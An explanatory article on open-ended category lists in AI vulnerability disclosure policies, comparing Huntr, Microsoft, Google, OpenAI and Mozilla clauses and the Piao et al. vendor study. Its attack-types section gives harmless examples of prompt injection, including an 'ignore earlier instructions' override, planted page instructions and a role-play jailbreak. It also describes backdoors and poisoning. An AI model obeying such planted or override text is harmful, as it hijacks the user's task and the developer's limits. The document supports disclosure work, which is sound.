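# Non-exhaustive category lists in AI vulnerability disclosure policies

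## What a disclosure policy decides, and the AI attacks it may name

A vulnerability disclosure policy is a company's published rules for reporting security flaws in its products. Many of these policies contain a category list, which names the kinds of flaw the company accepts or refuses, and some companies that deal with AI state that their list is incomplete. Huntr's *New top bounty*, for example, contains the rules of a program that pays outside researchers for flaws in the file formats that store AI models. Huntr names two categories, deserialization and backdoors, describes them as "not exhaustive", and asks anyone who finds something else to "please submit it anyway".

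That request is an open-ended clause, and it makes Huntr's category list an open list. Without the clause, Huntr would have a closed list, under which a company rejects any finding outside the categories it names. The difference affects only unlisted reports, meaning those that fit none of the categories.

In a hypothetical case, a researcher finds that a small, malformed model file makes the program that opens it use up all the computer's memory and crash. Huntr describes deserialization flaws as ones that let attackers inject a malicious payload while a model loads, and backdoors as malicious functions deliberately hidden in the model. The file contains no payload or hidden function, so it fits either category poorly at best, though the problem clearly lies in how a program handles a model format. What happens to the report depends on several decisions that are easy to confuse with one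 another.

(The program itself has outlived a change of owner. Huntr has belonged to the security company Palo Alto Networks since July 2025. It set June 30, 2026 as the last day for new reports on open-source software, and kept the model-file program open.)

### From finding to publication

*Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from Carnegie Mellon University's CERT/CC coordination center, divides a report's usual path into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness and deployment. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) gives detailed advice on most of them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with the US National Security Agency and counterparts in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain.

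The next step after discovery is to submit a report. CISA wants companies to state the minimum that a report must contain, such as a summary or a proof of concept, which is a small demonstration that the flaw is real. In this example, the crashing file would be enough. CISA also recommends a channel separate from customer support, where staff may overlook a report or accidentally disclose it. It recommends a first response within a set time, such as two or three business days. This response only confirms receipt, and the review can take much longer. Huntr aims to finish its review within 45 days.

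Triage is the first assessment of the report, in which staff decide whether the flaw is real, how serious it is and who should fix it. They would try to reproduce the crash, then work out who could cause it and whom it would hurt. Microsoft publishes the severity tables its staff use to triage flaws in AI systems. In those tables, prompt injection (explained below) is critical if the attacker can take another user's data without that user doing anything, and one grade lower if the user has to click on something first. A category list takes effect during triage. If the list is closed, staff can reject the crashing file without assessing how bad the crash is. An open list prevents this, at least in theory.

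The fix may be a patch or a change of settings. CISA advises companies to let the researcher check the fix and to search for other vulnerabilities of the same class. That search can show whether an odd report is a one-off or the start of a new category. Flaws in a model itself can be harder to remove than flaws in the code around it. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that the remedy may involve retraining the model, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose. They add that people who use a model over the internet usually cannot tell which version they have, and cannot reproduce the problem once the company has dealt with it.

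CERT/CC's six phases do not include payment. Companies that do pay set their own terms. Huntr, for example, pays up to $1,500 for flaws in pickle files (a common way of saving Python objects) and up to $3,000 for flaws in every other format. It ties the final amount to severity and impact, and calls that amount subjective.

Publication is the last step before users install the fix. The details stay under embargo until an agreed date to give the company time to work on the flaw. CISA warns that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk, since attackers may find the same flaw on their own. The announcement often includes a CVE ID, a standard identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures Program, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. Huntr cannot confirm a CVE ID or a publication date for reports to its model-file program, which it labels a beta. A researcher could therefore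 submit the crashing file and collect a reward without knowing whether the public will ever learn of the flaw.

### Four questions in one document

Many companies run this process without paying anyone. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, sorted AI vendors' reporting documents into three types: bug bounties, which offer money; disclosure programs, which set out scope and rules but offer no money; and bare security contacts, often just an email address with a few lines of text. Unpaid programs can still give researchers public recognition and some legal protection. CISA treats a disclosure program as something every software supplier should have and a bounty as an extra to consider later. Governments have also required disclosure policies rather than bounties. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* (2020) required US federal civilian agencies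 to publish them, and the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires suppliers to maintain them.

A disclosure policy has to establish four things, whether or not it offers payment: which products people may test, which kinds of flaw they may report, which reports (if any) earn money, and which testing has legal protection. The word "scope" is used for both the products and the kinds of flaw, which can be confusing.

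CISA argues that a policy should cover the widest possible range of products, because real attackers ignore boundaries such as a list of permitted internet addresses. Some companies leave even their list of products open-ended. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of Protect AI, an AI security company, applies to any digital assets the company owns, operates or maintains, "including but not limited to" a list of websites and code repositories.

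A policy can cover a product but exclude many complaints about it. Protect AI keeps a separate list of findings that do not typically qualify, whichever of its systems they concern. Microsoft does not count extracting a service's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, as a vulnerability. Such exclusions are as much a part of the category list as the named attacks.

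A disclosure policy can tell people where to report a flaw without offering to pay for the report. GitHub's *Ineligible submissions* excludes most open-source repositories from the company's bug bounty and directs reporters to the contact listed in each repository's security file.

Legal protection usually takes the form of a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the policy. The promise matters because testing someone else's system can look like a crime under anti-hacking laws such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In CISA's sample text, the company treats research as authorized if the researcher made a good-faith effort to comply with the policy, and it "will not recommend or pursue legal action". The company cannot make promises for third parties, so if one sues, it undertakes only to make that authorization known.

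Complying with the policy includes avoiding prohibited methods. CISA's examples of what a company might prohibit include introducing malware, copying or deleting data, social engineering (tricking people rather than machines) and denial-of-service attacks, which make a system unavailable to its users. A company may therefore want to hear about a flaw but forbid the most obvious way of demonstrating it. GitHub pays for denial-of-service flaws in an application's own logic, and has separate rules on how to research them responsibly. The researcher with the crashing file can open it on a personal laptop, but uploading it to a company's shared servers to see whether they crash could break the policy, even if the company would welcome the report.

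Huntr's request to submit other finds anyway settles only what people may report. Payment, products and legal protection all depend on other sentences.

### What counts as a vulnerability

Even when a policy invites reports of other vulnerabilities, the definition of "vulnerability" limits what its open list covers. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern organizations that assign CVE IDs, provide a standard definition. In short, a vulnerability is an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability.

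A weakness is the underlying mistake or missing protection. In the crashing file's case, it might be that the loading program uses the size given in the file without checking it. A vulnerability is an instance of that mistake in a particular product, so two programs that make the same mistake in separately written code have two vulnerabilities, and normally get two CVE IDs. Much of triage consists of matching the instance described in a report to a general kind named in a category list.

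The weakness must also be in a product, meaning something that a supplier provides. A general-purpose computer virus is harmful, but under the CVE rules it is not itself a vulnerability. "Can be exploited" means that an attacker could use the weakness to do harm, whether or not anyone has. A bug with no effect on security falls outside the definition. Flooding a service with more traffic than it can carry generally does too, because it takes brute force and no particular mistake by the supplier, although the lack of common defenses against such floods may count as a vulnerability.

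The three kinds of harm are to confidentiality, integrity and availability, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines in its glossary entry *security*. Confidentiality means preserving authorized restrictions on who can see information, and a chatbot that shows one customer another customer's address violates it. Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction, such as an outsider altering a stored invoice. Availability means timely and reliable access, which the crashing file prevents. The file therefore looks like a vulnerability under the CVE definition even if it fits neither of Huntr's two categories.

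The second half of the CVE definition is looser. It covers conditions or behaviors that allow someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy", meaning the rules about who may do what within a system, not a disclosure policy. The CVE Program accepts that the word "implicit" leaves a good deal to judgment. Under its rules, organizations that cannot reach a clear decision should lean towards assigning an ID, so that people can at least discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue. The rules also allow for new types of vulnerability as circumstances change, as happened when faster computers made older cryptographic algorithms insecure. They forbid basing the decision to assign an ID solely on whether the technology is artificial intelligence.

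AI models can go wrong without harming any of the three properties, so Cattell and colleagues proposed a wider term, "flaw", for any unexpected model behavior outside the intent and scope of the design.

### The attacks a policy may name

Category lists for AI systems mostly consist of attack types, which are classes of attack defined by how they work. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST report (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines the common ones. The examples below are deliberately harmless.

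Prompt injection exploits the way AI applications combine a developer's instructions with text from less trusted sources and pass it all to the model. In direct prompt injection, the user types instructions that override the developer's. For example, a developer tells a shoe shop's chatbot to discuss only shoes, but the chatbot writes a poem about the sea because a customer told it to ignore its earlier instructions.

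In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email, without having to use the system themselves. For example, an attacker could add a line to a recipe page telling AI assistants to end every summary with the word "pineapple". When a cook asks an assistant to summarize the page, the summary ends with "pineapple".

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get around restrictions on what a model will produce, including its refusals. For example, a quiz bot that refuses to give away answers might reveal them when a player asks it to act out a scene with a forgetful quizmaster. A single message can be both a jailbreak and a direct prompt injection, because a jailbreak is defined by the user's aim and a direct prompt injection by the method.

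An adversarial example is an input that someone has modified so that a trained model produces a wrong output. A few pixel changes, too slight for a person to notice, can make an image classifier label a photograph of a cat as a toaster.

Attackers can also interfere earlier, while a model is still learning. In data poisoning, the attacker controls part of the model's training data. For example, someone could add hundreds of tulip photographs labeled "rose" to a public collection, and a flower-naming app trained on it would start confusing the two flowers.

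A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger. For example, a backdoored image classifier might work normally until a picture has a small white square in one corner, then label it "teapot" whatever it shows. Vassilev and colleagues treat backdoors mainly as a result of poisoning, whereas Huntr applies the word to any malicious function deliberately embedded in a model. The same label can therefore cover different reports under different policies.

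The remaining two attacks extract information. In model extraction, the attacker works out a model's architecture or its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. For example, a student might send thousands of queries to a house-price estimator and use the replies to reconstruct its formula. Microsoft calls this model theft and includes building a functionally equivalent copy. It rates the severity from critical to low, depending on how confidential the model was.

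Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. For example, a poet might compare how confidently a model predicts the lines of one of her published poems with how confidently it predicts similar poems it cannot have seen, and conclude from the difference that hers was in the training data. This reveals little when the poem is already published, but if a model was trained on a hospital's data on a single disease, learning that a patient's record was included could reveal their diagnosis.

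The crashing model file is not one of these eight. Vassilev and colleagues describe their terminology as a starting point that is not meant to be exhaustive, so a company that copied every entry into its policy would still have an incomplete list.

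## What the open-ended clauses say

Most open-ended clauses are only a sentence or two long, but they differ more than they seem to. Huntr's *Submit a Model Format vulnerability* page, which sets out the model-file rules, has the plainest one, which asks people to submit other findings anyway. Microsoft has a note above its table of harmful content and a longer paragraph at the end of its severity classification. Google (2023) published a table of criteria for AI bug reports that lists five named categories, from prompt attacks to model theft, and a sixth entry for any flaw "other than what is listed above".

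OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty has two open-ended clauses (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI launched the program in March 2026 to pay for reports of misuse and safety risks that may not count as security vulnerabilities. One clause covers harmful actions by AI agents, which are products that act on a user's behalf, and the other covers everything else.

Of the four companies, only Google is known to have replaced its text. It first copied the table, including the sixth entry, into its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, the binding rules of a bounty for misuse of its products. Then Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, announced a separate AI bounty and moved the AI issues there. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* counts eight categories in the new program and quotes Google staff as admitting that "the scope of AI rewards wasn’t always clear". Neither the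 announcement nor SecurityWeek's summary, *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, mentions an entry for unlisted flaws. The 2023 wording is still a good example of how a large company drafts such a clause, but a researcher should not rely on it today.

### The five parts

The four companies' clauses draw on five elements: an admission that the list is incomplete, an invitation to report other flaws, a condition those reports must meet, some discretion the company keeps, and a promise to update the list. No company includes all five.

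| Text | Admission | Invitation | Condition | Discretion | Promise to update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huntr | Yes | Yes | Only that the flaw concerns a model format | Over the amount paid | No |
| Microsoft | Yes, twice | Only for safety and societal harm | None specific to unlisted reports | Over how to classify the report | Yes, without a deadline |
| Google, 2023 | Implied | Yes | Must be a valid security or abuse issue | Over payment, in the program rules | No |
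| OpenAI, agent provision | Implied | Yes | Plausible and material harm | Over payment, in the program rules | No |
| OpenAI, general provision | Implied | Weak ("may be considered") | Direct path to user harm, and a discrete fix | Over whether the report is in scope at all | No |

Admitting that a list is incomplete commits a company to very little. Microsoft "recognizes that this list may not encompass all vulnerability types", but it could still reject every report of an unlisted type. The admission mainly means that readers can't assume an unlisted type is excluded. Google and OpenAI don't make the admission outright, but they use phrases like "not listed above", which make sense only if the list is incomplete. Piao and colleagues quote the opposite clause from Atlassian, which makes workplace software: "AI issues not mentioned explicitly above are considered ineligible."

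An invitation to report unlisted issues is more useful, because it at least implies that someone will read the report. Huntr goes furthest. Its 45-day review target applies to all submissions, including unlisted ones. Its maximum rewards depend on file format, not category, so a report of the crashing model file from the earlier example could in principle earn as much as one of a textbook deserialization flaw in the same format.

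Microsoft is more reserved than its two admissions suggest. It "actively welcome[s]" submissions about safety and societal harm, but it says so in the half of the document on harmful content. The half on security contains no invitation to report new types of attack, so people have to infer that such reports are welcome from the closing paragraph, where Microsoft mentions learning from submitted cases. Microsoft's older rules also cover some reports that seem to fit no category. For instance, if someone obtains training data through a misconfigured storage account, staff assess the leak under the company's existing definition of information disclosure, because the attacker did not use the model to infer anything.

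The conditions in these clauses vary the most. Google required an unlisted flaw to meet the program's general qualifications, and directly below that it excluded harmful uses that other tools already make possible, issues Google already knew about, and complaints about copyright. OpenAI asks for "plausible and material harm" under its agent provision. For the listed category next to it, in which an attacker's text hijacks someone else's agent, the attack must work at least half the time. An unlisted report therefore faces a vaguer test, which could be easier or harder to pass depending on who reads the report.

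Besides a direct path to user harm, the general provision requires "actionable, discrete remediation steps". This second condition is hard to meet when the remedy for a flaw in a model may be to retrain it. It is consistent with OpenAI's earlier position, which Piao and colleagues quote, that model security issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". OpenAI will now consider an unlisted flaw, but only if it has a specific fix, as an ordinary bug does.

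The outcome of a report can depend heavily on the clause's condition. In a hypothetical case, a researcher finds that an AI agent for booking trips cancels all of a user's reservations after reading one hotel's badly formatted cancellation policy. Nobody planted instructions in the page, so this is not prompt injection. The report would have a good chance under OpenAI's agent provision, because lost bookings are a material harm and the provision does not require an attacker. Google's abuse rules required an attack scenario, so the researcher would have had to show how someone could trigger the cancellations on purpose. Microsoft's closing paragraph contains no test, so the company's staff would decide for themselves what kind of issue this was.

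Conditions restrict researchers, but they also give them grounds to argue their case. Discretion removes some of those grounds, and Microsoft and OpenAI each keep it over a different decision about unlisted reports. Microsoft reserves the right to classify uncovered issues "at our discretion", which affects an issue's recorded severity and therefore how Microsoft handles it. OpenAI decides "on a case-by-case basis" whether a report under the general provision is in scope at all.

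Discretion over payment is broader and usually covers reports of listed flaws too. Google said that the decision whether to pay had to be "entirely at our discretion" and that it could cancel the program at any time. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports a similar reservation in OpenAI's rules, which allow rewards of up to $7,500. A researcher who reports an unlisted flaw also has no guarantee that the report belongs in the program, at least under OpenAI's general provision.

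Only Microsoft promises to update its list. It commits to "continuously updating this list based on trends identified through submitted cases", and to taking part in international efforts to agree on which vulnerabilities matter most. It gives no timetable, and the word "trends" suggests that one unusual report will not be enough to change the list. The promise also helps later researchers more than the person who sends the first report, whose case Microsoft will have classified before the update. Huntr comes close to a promise when it says it is "constantly on the lookout for new threat vectors", but this does not oblige it to add a third category when it finds a new vector.

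### Similar clauses at Mozilla, Anthropic and Meta

Mozilla runs a bounty program called 0DIN that pays for flaws in other companies' generative models. Its terms, last updated on October 2, 2026, contain two open-ended lists. The first is of commonly used models and applications, "including but not limited to" those of OpenAI, Meta, Google and others. The second uses nearly the same phrase to introduce five kinds of model flaw, from extracting a prompt to extracting the model's weights. To qualify, a flaw must be new, affect the latest generation of a model, and lie in the model itself rather than the surrounding software. Bounties are discretionary. Mozilla warns that the terms may change and promises to notify researchers it has already dealt with, but it does not commit to revising the terms.

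0DIN also lets researchers send a short abstract before they write a full report, an option none of the other four texts offers. Within three business days, 0DIN will tell them whether the flaw is in scope and roughly what it might pay. For someone with an unlisted flaw, this may help more than any wording about exhaustiveness, because they don't have to guess how the clause applies. The answer is preliminary, since 0DIN validates the full report afterwards.

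0DIN's rules for applications are narrower, leaving only the list of outcomes open. An eligible flaw must start with a prompt injection and end in an unauthorized action. 0DIN gives reading data, changing data and running code as examples of such actions. A file leak caused any other way would not qualify under this rule, however serious.

A policy can also list a category that it does not reward or accept, so researchers have to read the exceptions as well as the headings to know whether a company will take their report. 0DIN's *Program Scope* sets a price of $100 for prompt extraction but marks the category "N/A" for every model on the page, including the final entry for "Other Models". Microsoft's content table includes material depicting child sexual abuse, but its security response center cannot accept that material and directs people to other channels.

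Piao and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that it "actively seek[s] any reports on model safety concerns". The word "any" makes an open-ended clause more or less unnecessary for that subject. Anthropic has also opened a much narrower program on HackerOne, a platform that hosts bounties and disclosure programs, for one type of attack, "cyber jailbreaks" of its Fable 5 model.

Piao and colleagues put Meta in the group of vendors that most actively support AI reports, but the passages they quote from its policy are all restrictive, and none is an open-ended clause. Meta excludes behavior that "cannot consistently be reproduced" and reduces the payment for some flaws, for instance when an attacker would gain only limited internal access.

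### Open categories and closed product lists

A company can accept reports of any kind of flaw and still strictly limit where people may look for them. Protect AI, which ran Huntr before Palo Alto Networks took over, left the categories open on Huntr. But its own disclosure policy, which covers its websites and tools, excludes "any service not expressly listed above, including connected services" and does not authorize anyone to test such a service.

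This exclusion contradicts the "including but not limited to" at the start of the same policy. If a researcher found a flaw on a Protect AI site that the policy doesn't name, the researcher could cite the opening words and the company could cite the exclusion. Following the exclusion would be sensible because it is the sentence about authorization. The policy also invites anyone who is unsure to ask before going further.

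The policy is much less restrictive about kinds of flaw. Protect AI asks for reports of vulnerabilities, privacy issues, exposed data "or other security issues". Even its long list of findings that do not normally qualify has an exception for those with exceptional security impact. The product list includes huntr.com, so this policy covers flaws in the site itself, while flaws in model formats go through the program that the site hosts.

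HiddenLayer, another AI security company, has a closed product list without the contradiction. Its *Responsible disclosure policy* names the company's internet domains and two products, excludes everything else, and treats testing outside the list as unauthorized.

Companies have a good reason to treat the two lists differently. An unexpected kind of report takes some time to read, whereas an unexpected test can interrupt a service or expose customers' data, and the service may belong to a supplier whose systems the company has no right to let researchers test. The product list also sets the limits of the safe harbor, so a vague one leaves researchers unsure whether they are breaking the law. Huntr declares all model formats in scope and asks people to get in touch if it has missed any. It can be this open because a researcher can test a model file on a personal computer, so nobody has to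 authorize access.

0DIN's list of models is open, but the models belong to other companies, and Mozilla cannot give permission to test them. Its terms encourage researchers to use test accounts and avoid disrupting services, but contain no safe harbor. The open list therefore shows what Mozilla might pay for, and researchers still have to check the model developer's own rules. 0DIN's scope page is also less open about applications than its terms are. It names eight applications and has no entry for others.

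Companies can avoid choosing between a closed list and a vague one by using a principle to define which products are in scope. In its general bounty rules, Google says that any web service it owns that handles "reasonably sensitive user data" is meant to be in scope, and lists domains as examples. Its 2025 AI program takes a similar approach. According to SecurityWeek, the lowest of the program's three product tiers covers other AI features in Google products, with certain exceptions. Researchers can apply rules like these to products that Google launches later.

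### Where the "not exhaustive" sentence came from

Huntr's clause also appears, slightly altered, under another company's name. Piao and colleagues quote Hugging Face, which hosts a large public collection of AI models, to illustrate how some vendors extend their scope to novel vulnerabilities. In their quotation, the categories "are not exhaustive" and the company will "always keep an eye out for new threat vectors". Huntr's version begins and ends with the same words but has "constantly on the lookout" in the middle. The wording is too similar to be a coincidence, so either one company borrowed from the other or the quotation is misattributed.

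Several details suggest that the quotation is attributed to the wrong organization. Piao and colleagues give no address for it. They searched for policies on Huntr, HackerOne and another platform, and merged a company's documents when it had them on several platforms. Huntr also had ties to Hugging Face. According to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*, the company launched the model-file program at the same time as a partnership with Hugging Face, and used the reports to improve its scans of the models there. Huntr's *Select your report type* lists Hugging Face's Transformers library as an example of software that people can report on. Someone looking for Hugging Face's policy could easily have ended up on Huntr's pages.

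At least one other quotation in the study appears to be misattributed. Piao and colleagues credit Microsoft with a definition of adversarial perturbation that contains the phrase "results in a deterministic, but highly unexpected output". Google used exactly those words in 2023, including the ungrammatical "results", and Microsoft's current table describes the attack quite differently. The study also quotes LangChain, which makes tools for building AI applications, as "focused on machine learning model file formats", which is Huntr's focus and would be an odd one for LangChain.

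The evidence is not conclusive. The middle of the sentence differs, and people who copy a quotation normally copy all of it, so Piao and colleagues may have been quoting another text, perhaps an older version of Huntr's page. Hugging Face could also have used the sentence somewhere the public cannot see. A copy of its *Security Policy* for the Transformers library directs reports to a private, invitation-only program on HackerOne.

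Huntr certainly publishes the sentence and applies it to model formats. There is no confirmation that Hugging Face ever did so, and a mix-up is the more likely explanation. If it was a mix-up, the study has one fewer confirmed example of a vendor with an open list, and it had very few to begin with.

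## How common open lists are among AI vendors

Open lists are rare. Piao and colleagues studied 264 AI vendors and counted four that extended their scope to unknown or novel vulnerabilities. That is 1.5% of all vendors, or 8.3% of the 48 whose policies mentioned AI vulnerabilities. If the Hugging Face quotation really came from Huntr, the count drops to three, which is 1.1% of all vendors and 6.3% of the 48.

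The percentage of the 48 is the fairer measure, since a vendor that has written nothing about AI has no AI category list to leave open. A narrower base may be fairer still, because only 56% of the policies that mention AI, about 27 of the 48, say which kinds of vulnerability are eligible. If the four vendors with open lists are all in that group, about one in seven vendors with a list of accepted kinds left it open. Lists of refused kinds are more common, appearing in 79% of the policies that mention AI.

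### How the study worked

The sample came from Gartner, a market research company that lists products by AI category. Piao and colleagues used nine categories, including foundation models, code assistants and data science platforms, and merged the entries so that each company counted once. They then looked for each company's disclosure policy on bug bounty platforms, in web search results and in "security.txt" files, a standard place for websites to post security contacts. They found no reporting channel for 96 companies and collected 168 policy documents from the rest.

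For the 48 vendors that mentioned AI vulnerabilities, they extracted every passage on AI and divided the text into 422 units, each containing one complete idea. Two of them independently labeled the same random sample of 100 units. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.816. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of units on which the two coders agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement was no better than chance, and 1 means it was perfect. For example, if the coders would have agreed on 20% of the units by chance, a kappa of 0.816 would mean that they agreed on about 85%.

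This high score is weak evidence about the open lists in particular. If open-ended clauses made up four of the 422 units, a random 100 would contain only about one of them, and one author coded the other 322 units alone. The published codebook also has no separate label for such clauses; the closest is "Encouragement of AI-related Submissions". The count of four therefore depends heavily on one person's reading.

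### Three profiles

Piao and colleagues sorted all 264 vendors into three profiles: 46 proactive, 115 silent and 103 restrictive. The labels are a little misleading because vendors within each profile would treat a report in an unlisted category very differently.

The proactive group includes nine "active supporters", which explain what they want and give researchers some help with testing. All four open lists belong to these nine. Some active supporters also make exceptions to their exclusions, usually for flaws that demonstrably cause harm or come with a strong proof of concept. The travel company Priceline, for instance, reviews AI vulnerabilities case by case and pays for those that someone can exploit "in a meaningful way". Such a clause can help a researcher who finds an unusual flaw, even if the vendor doesn't describe its list as incomplete.

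Another 29 proactive vendors are "integrationists", which add AI to an existing policy with little explanation. Glean, which makes workplace search software, lists "LLM related attacks: Data exfiltration; Insecure output handling" and doesn't describe either. A researcher who finds a third kind of attack can't tell from this list whether Glean would refuse the report.

Piao and colleagues counted five integrationists that accept only well-known attack types. Their example is Atlassian, which states that AI issues it does not mention are ineligible. The paper quotes no such rule from the other four, so some of those lists may be closed only in that they don't invite other reports. By these counts, closed lists are about as rare as open ones, and 39 of the 48 vendors are in neither group.

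Atlassian also appears as an example of an active supporter, because it points researchers to documentation for testing its AI features. This may be a mistake, since each vendor should have only one profile. But a company can help people test its products and still reject reports of any kind of flaw it hasn't listed.

The last eight proactive vendors don't accept AI issues under their main policy but offer a "back channel" for them, an email address or form without rewards, so the label "proactive" is generous. Brave, which makes a web browser, rules out "AI misuse" and "issues with models" in this way.

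Most of the restrictive vendors, 96 companies, have no reporting channel and no written restriction. Only seven vendors have a channel and explicitly refuse AI reports. Tripadvisor's policy has the broadest wording: "Attacks against our artificial intelligence systems are ineligible". The shopping site Skroutz excludes its chatbot, and the bank Nubank describes reports about applications based on language models as "temporarily out of scope". These rules refuse both familiar and novel attacks, so an open-ended clause would make sense only if the company first accepted some AI reports.

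### Silence compared with a closed list

The 115 silent vendors accept security reports but have no rules about AI vulnerabilities. Of these, 66 run their own programs or publish a contact. The other 49 use platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which have added AI categories to their vulnerability classifications. A researcher may therefore be able to select "prompt injection" on the form even though the vendor has never said whether it wants such reports.

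A policy that lists no categories can leave more room for a new attack type than a closed list does. For example, the trip-booking agent might cancel a user's reservations after reading a badly formatted hotel page. Under a rule like Atlassian's, staff can reject the report because no listed category covers it. Under a policy that only asks for security vulnerabilities, the researcher can argue that the agent destroyed stored data without permission, which is a loss of integrity, and staff have to consider that argument even if they end up disagreeing.

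Piao and colleagues use Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, as an example. They found nothing about AI vulnerabilities in its policy, even though Cursor had patched a flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to make its agent run arbitrary code. Cursor's documentation directs anyone who finds a vulnerability to the company's security page on GitHub.

A later dispute shows the disadvantage of this arrangement. The security company Mindgard found that Cursor on Windows could run a malicious program named git.exe if the file was in the main folder of a project the user opened. Editors have good reason to run Git, which programmers use to track changes to code. According to The Stack's *Cursor says seven-month unresolved bug is not its responsibility*, the researchers said Cursor had failed to patch the flaw for seven months.

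Cursor explained in *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* that the report was out of scope for its bug bounty because customers decide which repositories, prompts and outside content to bring into the editor, and flaws that depend on malicious material already being there are generally ineligible. The company still announced a fix in August 2026, and it admitted that it had not replied to the researcher promptly.

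The git.exe flaw is an ordinary software flaw in an AI product, but Cursor's explanation also covers prompts and outside content. A strict reading would therefore exclude many indirect prompt injections, possibly including the kind Cursor had patched before, though the word "generally" leaves some room for exceptions. When a policy doesn't mention an unfamiliar attack, staff can accept it, but they can also refuse it for a reason the researcher couldn't have read beforehand.

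### Which types vendors accept

Piao and colleagues also counted how often vendors named each type of AI vulnerability as in or out of scope. The percentages below come from those counts.

| Group | Type | In scope | Out of scope | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | System integrity | 5 | 1 | 83% |
| System | Supply chain | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| System | Resource consumption | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| System | Data access | 9 | 0 | 100% |
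| System | Authorization | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| System | Authentication | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| Model | Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Model | Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Model | Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Model | Inference | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Model | Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Model | Data leakage | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| Model | Adversarial example | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Feature | Policy violations | 4 | 1 | 80% |
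| Feature | Information disclosure | 7 | 2 | 78% |
| Feature | Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Feature | Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |
| Feature | Others | 3 | 4 | 43% |

The study reports two of these rates inconsistently. For harmful output, it gives 45% in some places and 42% in another. For hallucination (confident but false statements by a model), it gives both 14% and 17%. The counts support 45% and 14%.

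In the system group, where the types mostly describe which protection an attacker broke, vendors accept 29 of 32 mentions (91%). The rate falls to 69% for attacks on models and 50% for problems with AI features, such as chatbot output. Of 33 bounty programs with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 used the same reward structure as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most traditional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

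The problems that vendors most often refuse are also among the most visible to the public. Toxic content and false or misleading information accounted for 47% of the reported AI incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to these vendors. The incidents came from a database that relies heavily on news coverage, which probably inflates that share.

The acceptance rates count only the vendors that mentioned each type, so they are easy to misread. Model extraction has a 90% acceptance rate but only ten mentions. If each mention came from a different vendor, 38 of the 48 vendors did not name it. Harmful output, the most frequently mentioned type, has 22 mentions, so every type in the table is missing from the policies of more than half of these vendors.

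This makes open-ended clauses more important than the phrase "novel vulnerabilities" suggests. An unlisted report may describe a well-known attack that the vendor did not list. The crashing model file is an example. Its closest match in the table is resource consumption, which has two mentions, one as in scope and one as out of scope.

### How far to trust the count

With only four cases, one more open list would raise the share of the 48 from 8.3% to 10.4%. It also isn't certain that the four are separate companies. Piao and colleagues report that seven of the nine active supporters explicitly encourage AI reports and that four "other" vendors extend their scope to novel flaws. That adds up to 11 in a group of nine, so either some vendors did both or the numbers count passages of text.

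The denominator is also uncertain. The study reports that 48 vendors mention AI, but the 46 proactive vendors and the seven that exclude AI add up to 53 with a stated position on it. The study doesn't explain the difference, or why Tripadvisor, Skroutz and Nubank are on lists of AI vendors. With 53 as the base, four open lists would be 7.5%, so the broad result still holds.

Public documents can't show how common open lists are in private programs, and ten vendors in the sample had programs whose scope only invited researchers could see. The Gartner lists also leave out many smaller companies that add someone else's model to their own product, and Piao and colleagues suspect that few of those have written rules on AI flaws. Counting policies also doesn't measure how often staff accept reports outside the listed categories, whatever the policy says.

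The data from Piao and colleagues end in August 2025. They presented the study at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2026 with the same totals, and their 2026 poster adds no newer policies. No one appears to have replicated the study. Since August 2025, OpenAI has added its open-ended clauses, and Google may have made its list less open when it replaced its 2023 table. Piao and colleagues don't name all four vendors with open lists, so their count can't be updated exactly.

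The closest later work is *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which compares 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, including four run by AI developers along with those of security coordinators and incident databases. Longpre and colleagues did not count open lists, but they found that a system's scope is often ambiguous even after a careful reading of its documentation. For example, OpenAI had more than one channel for the same category of problem, and Google defined four kinds of prompt attack but accepted only three in its bounty program. They also built a shared reporting form that accepts every kind of flaw and can send one report to several organizations. A researcher can use it without first finding the right category, though a developer that receives the report may still apply its own list.

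## Why AI vulnerability types are hard to define in advance

Five difficulties keep companies from listing every kind of flaw their AI systems might have, so their disclosure policies need an open-ended clause to cover reports of unlisted flaws. Ordinary software has milder versions of most of these difficulties, which is one reason some security experts think AI doesn't need its own category list.

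### Models have no complete specification

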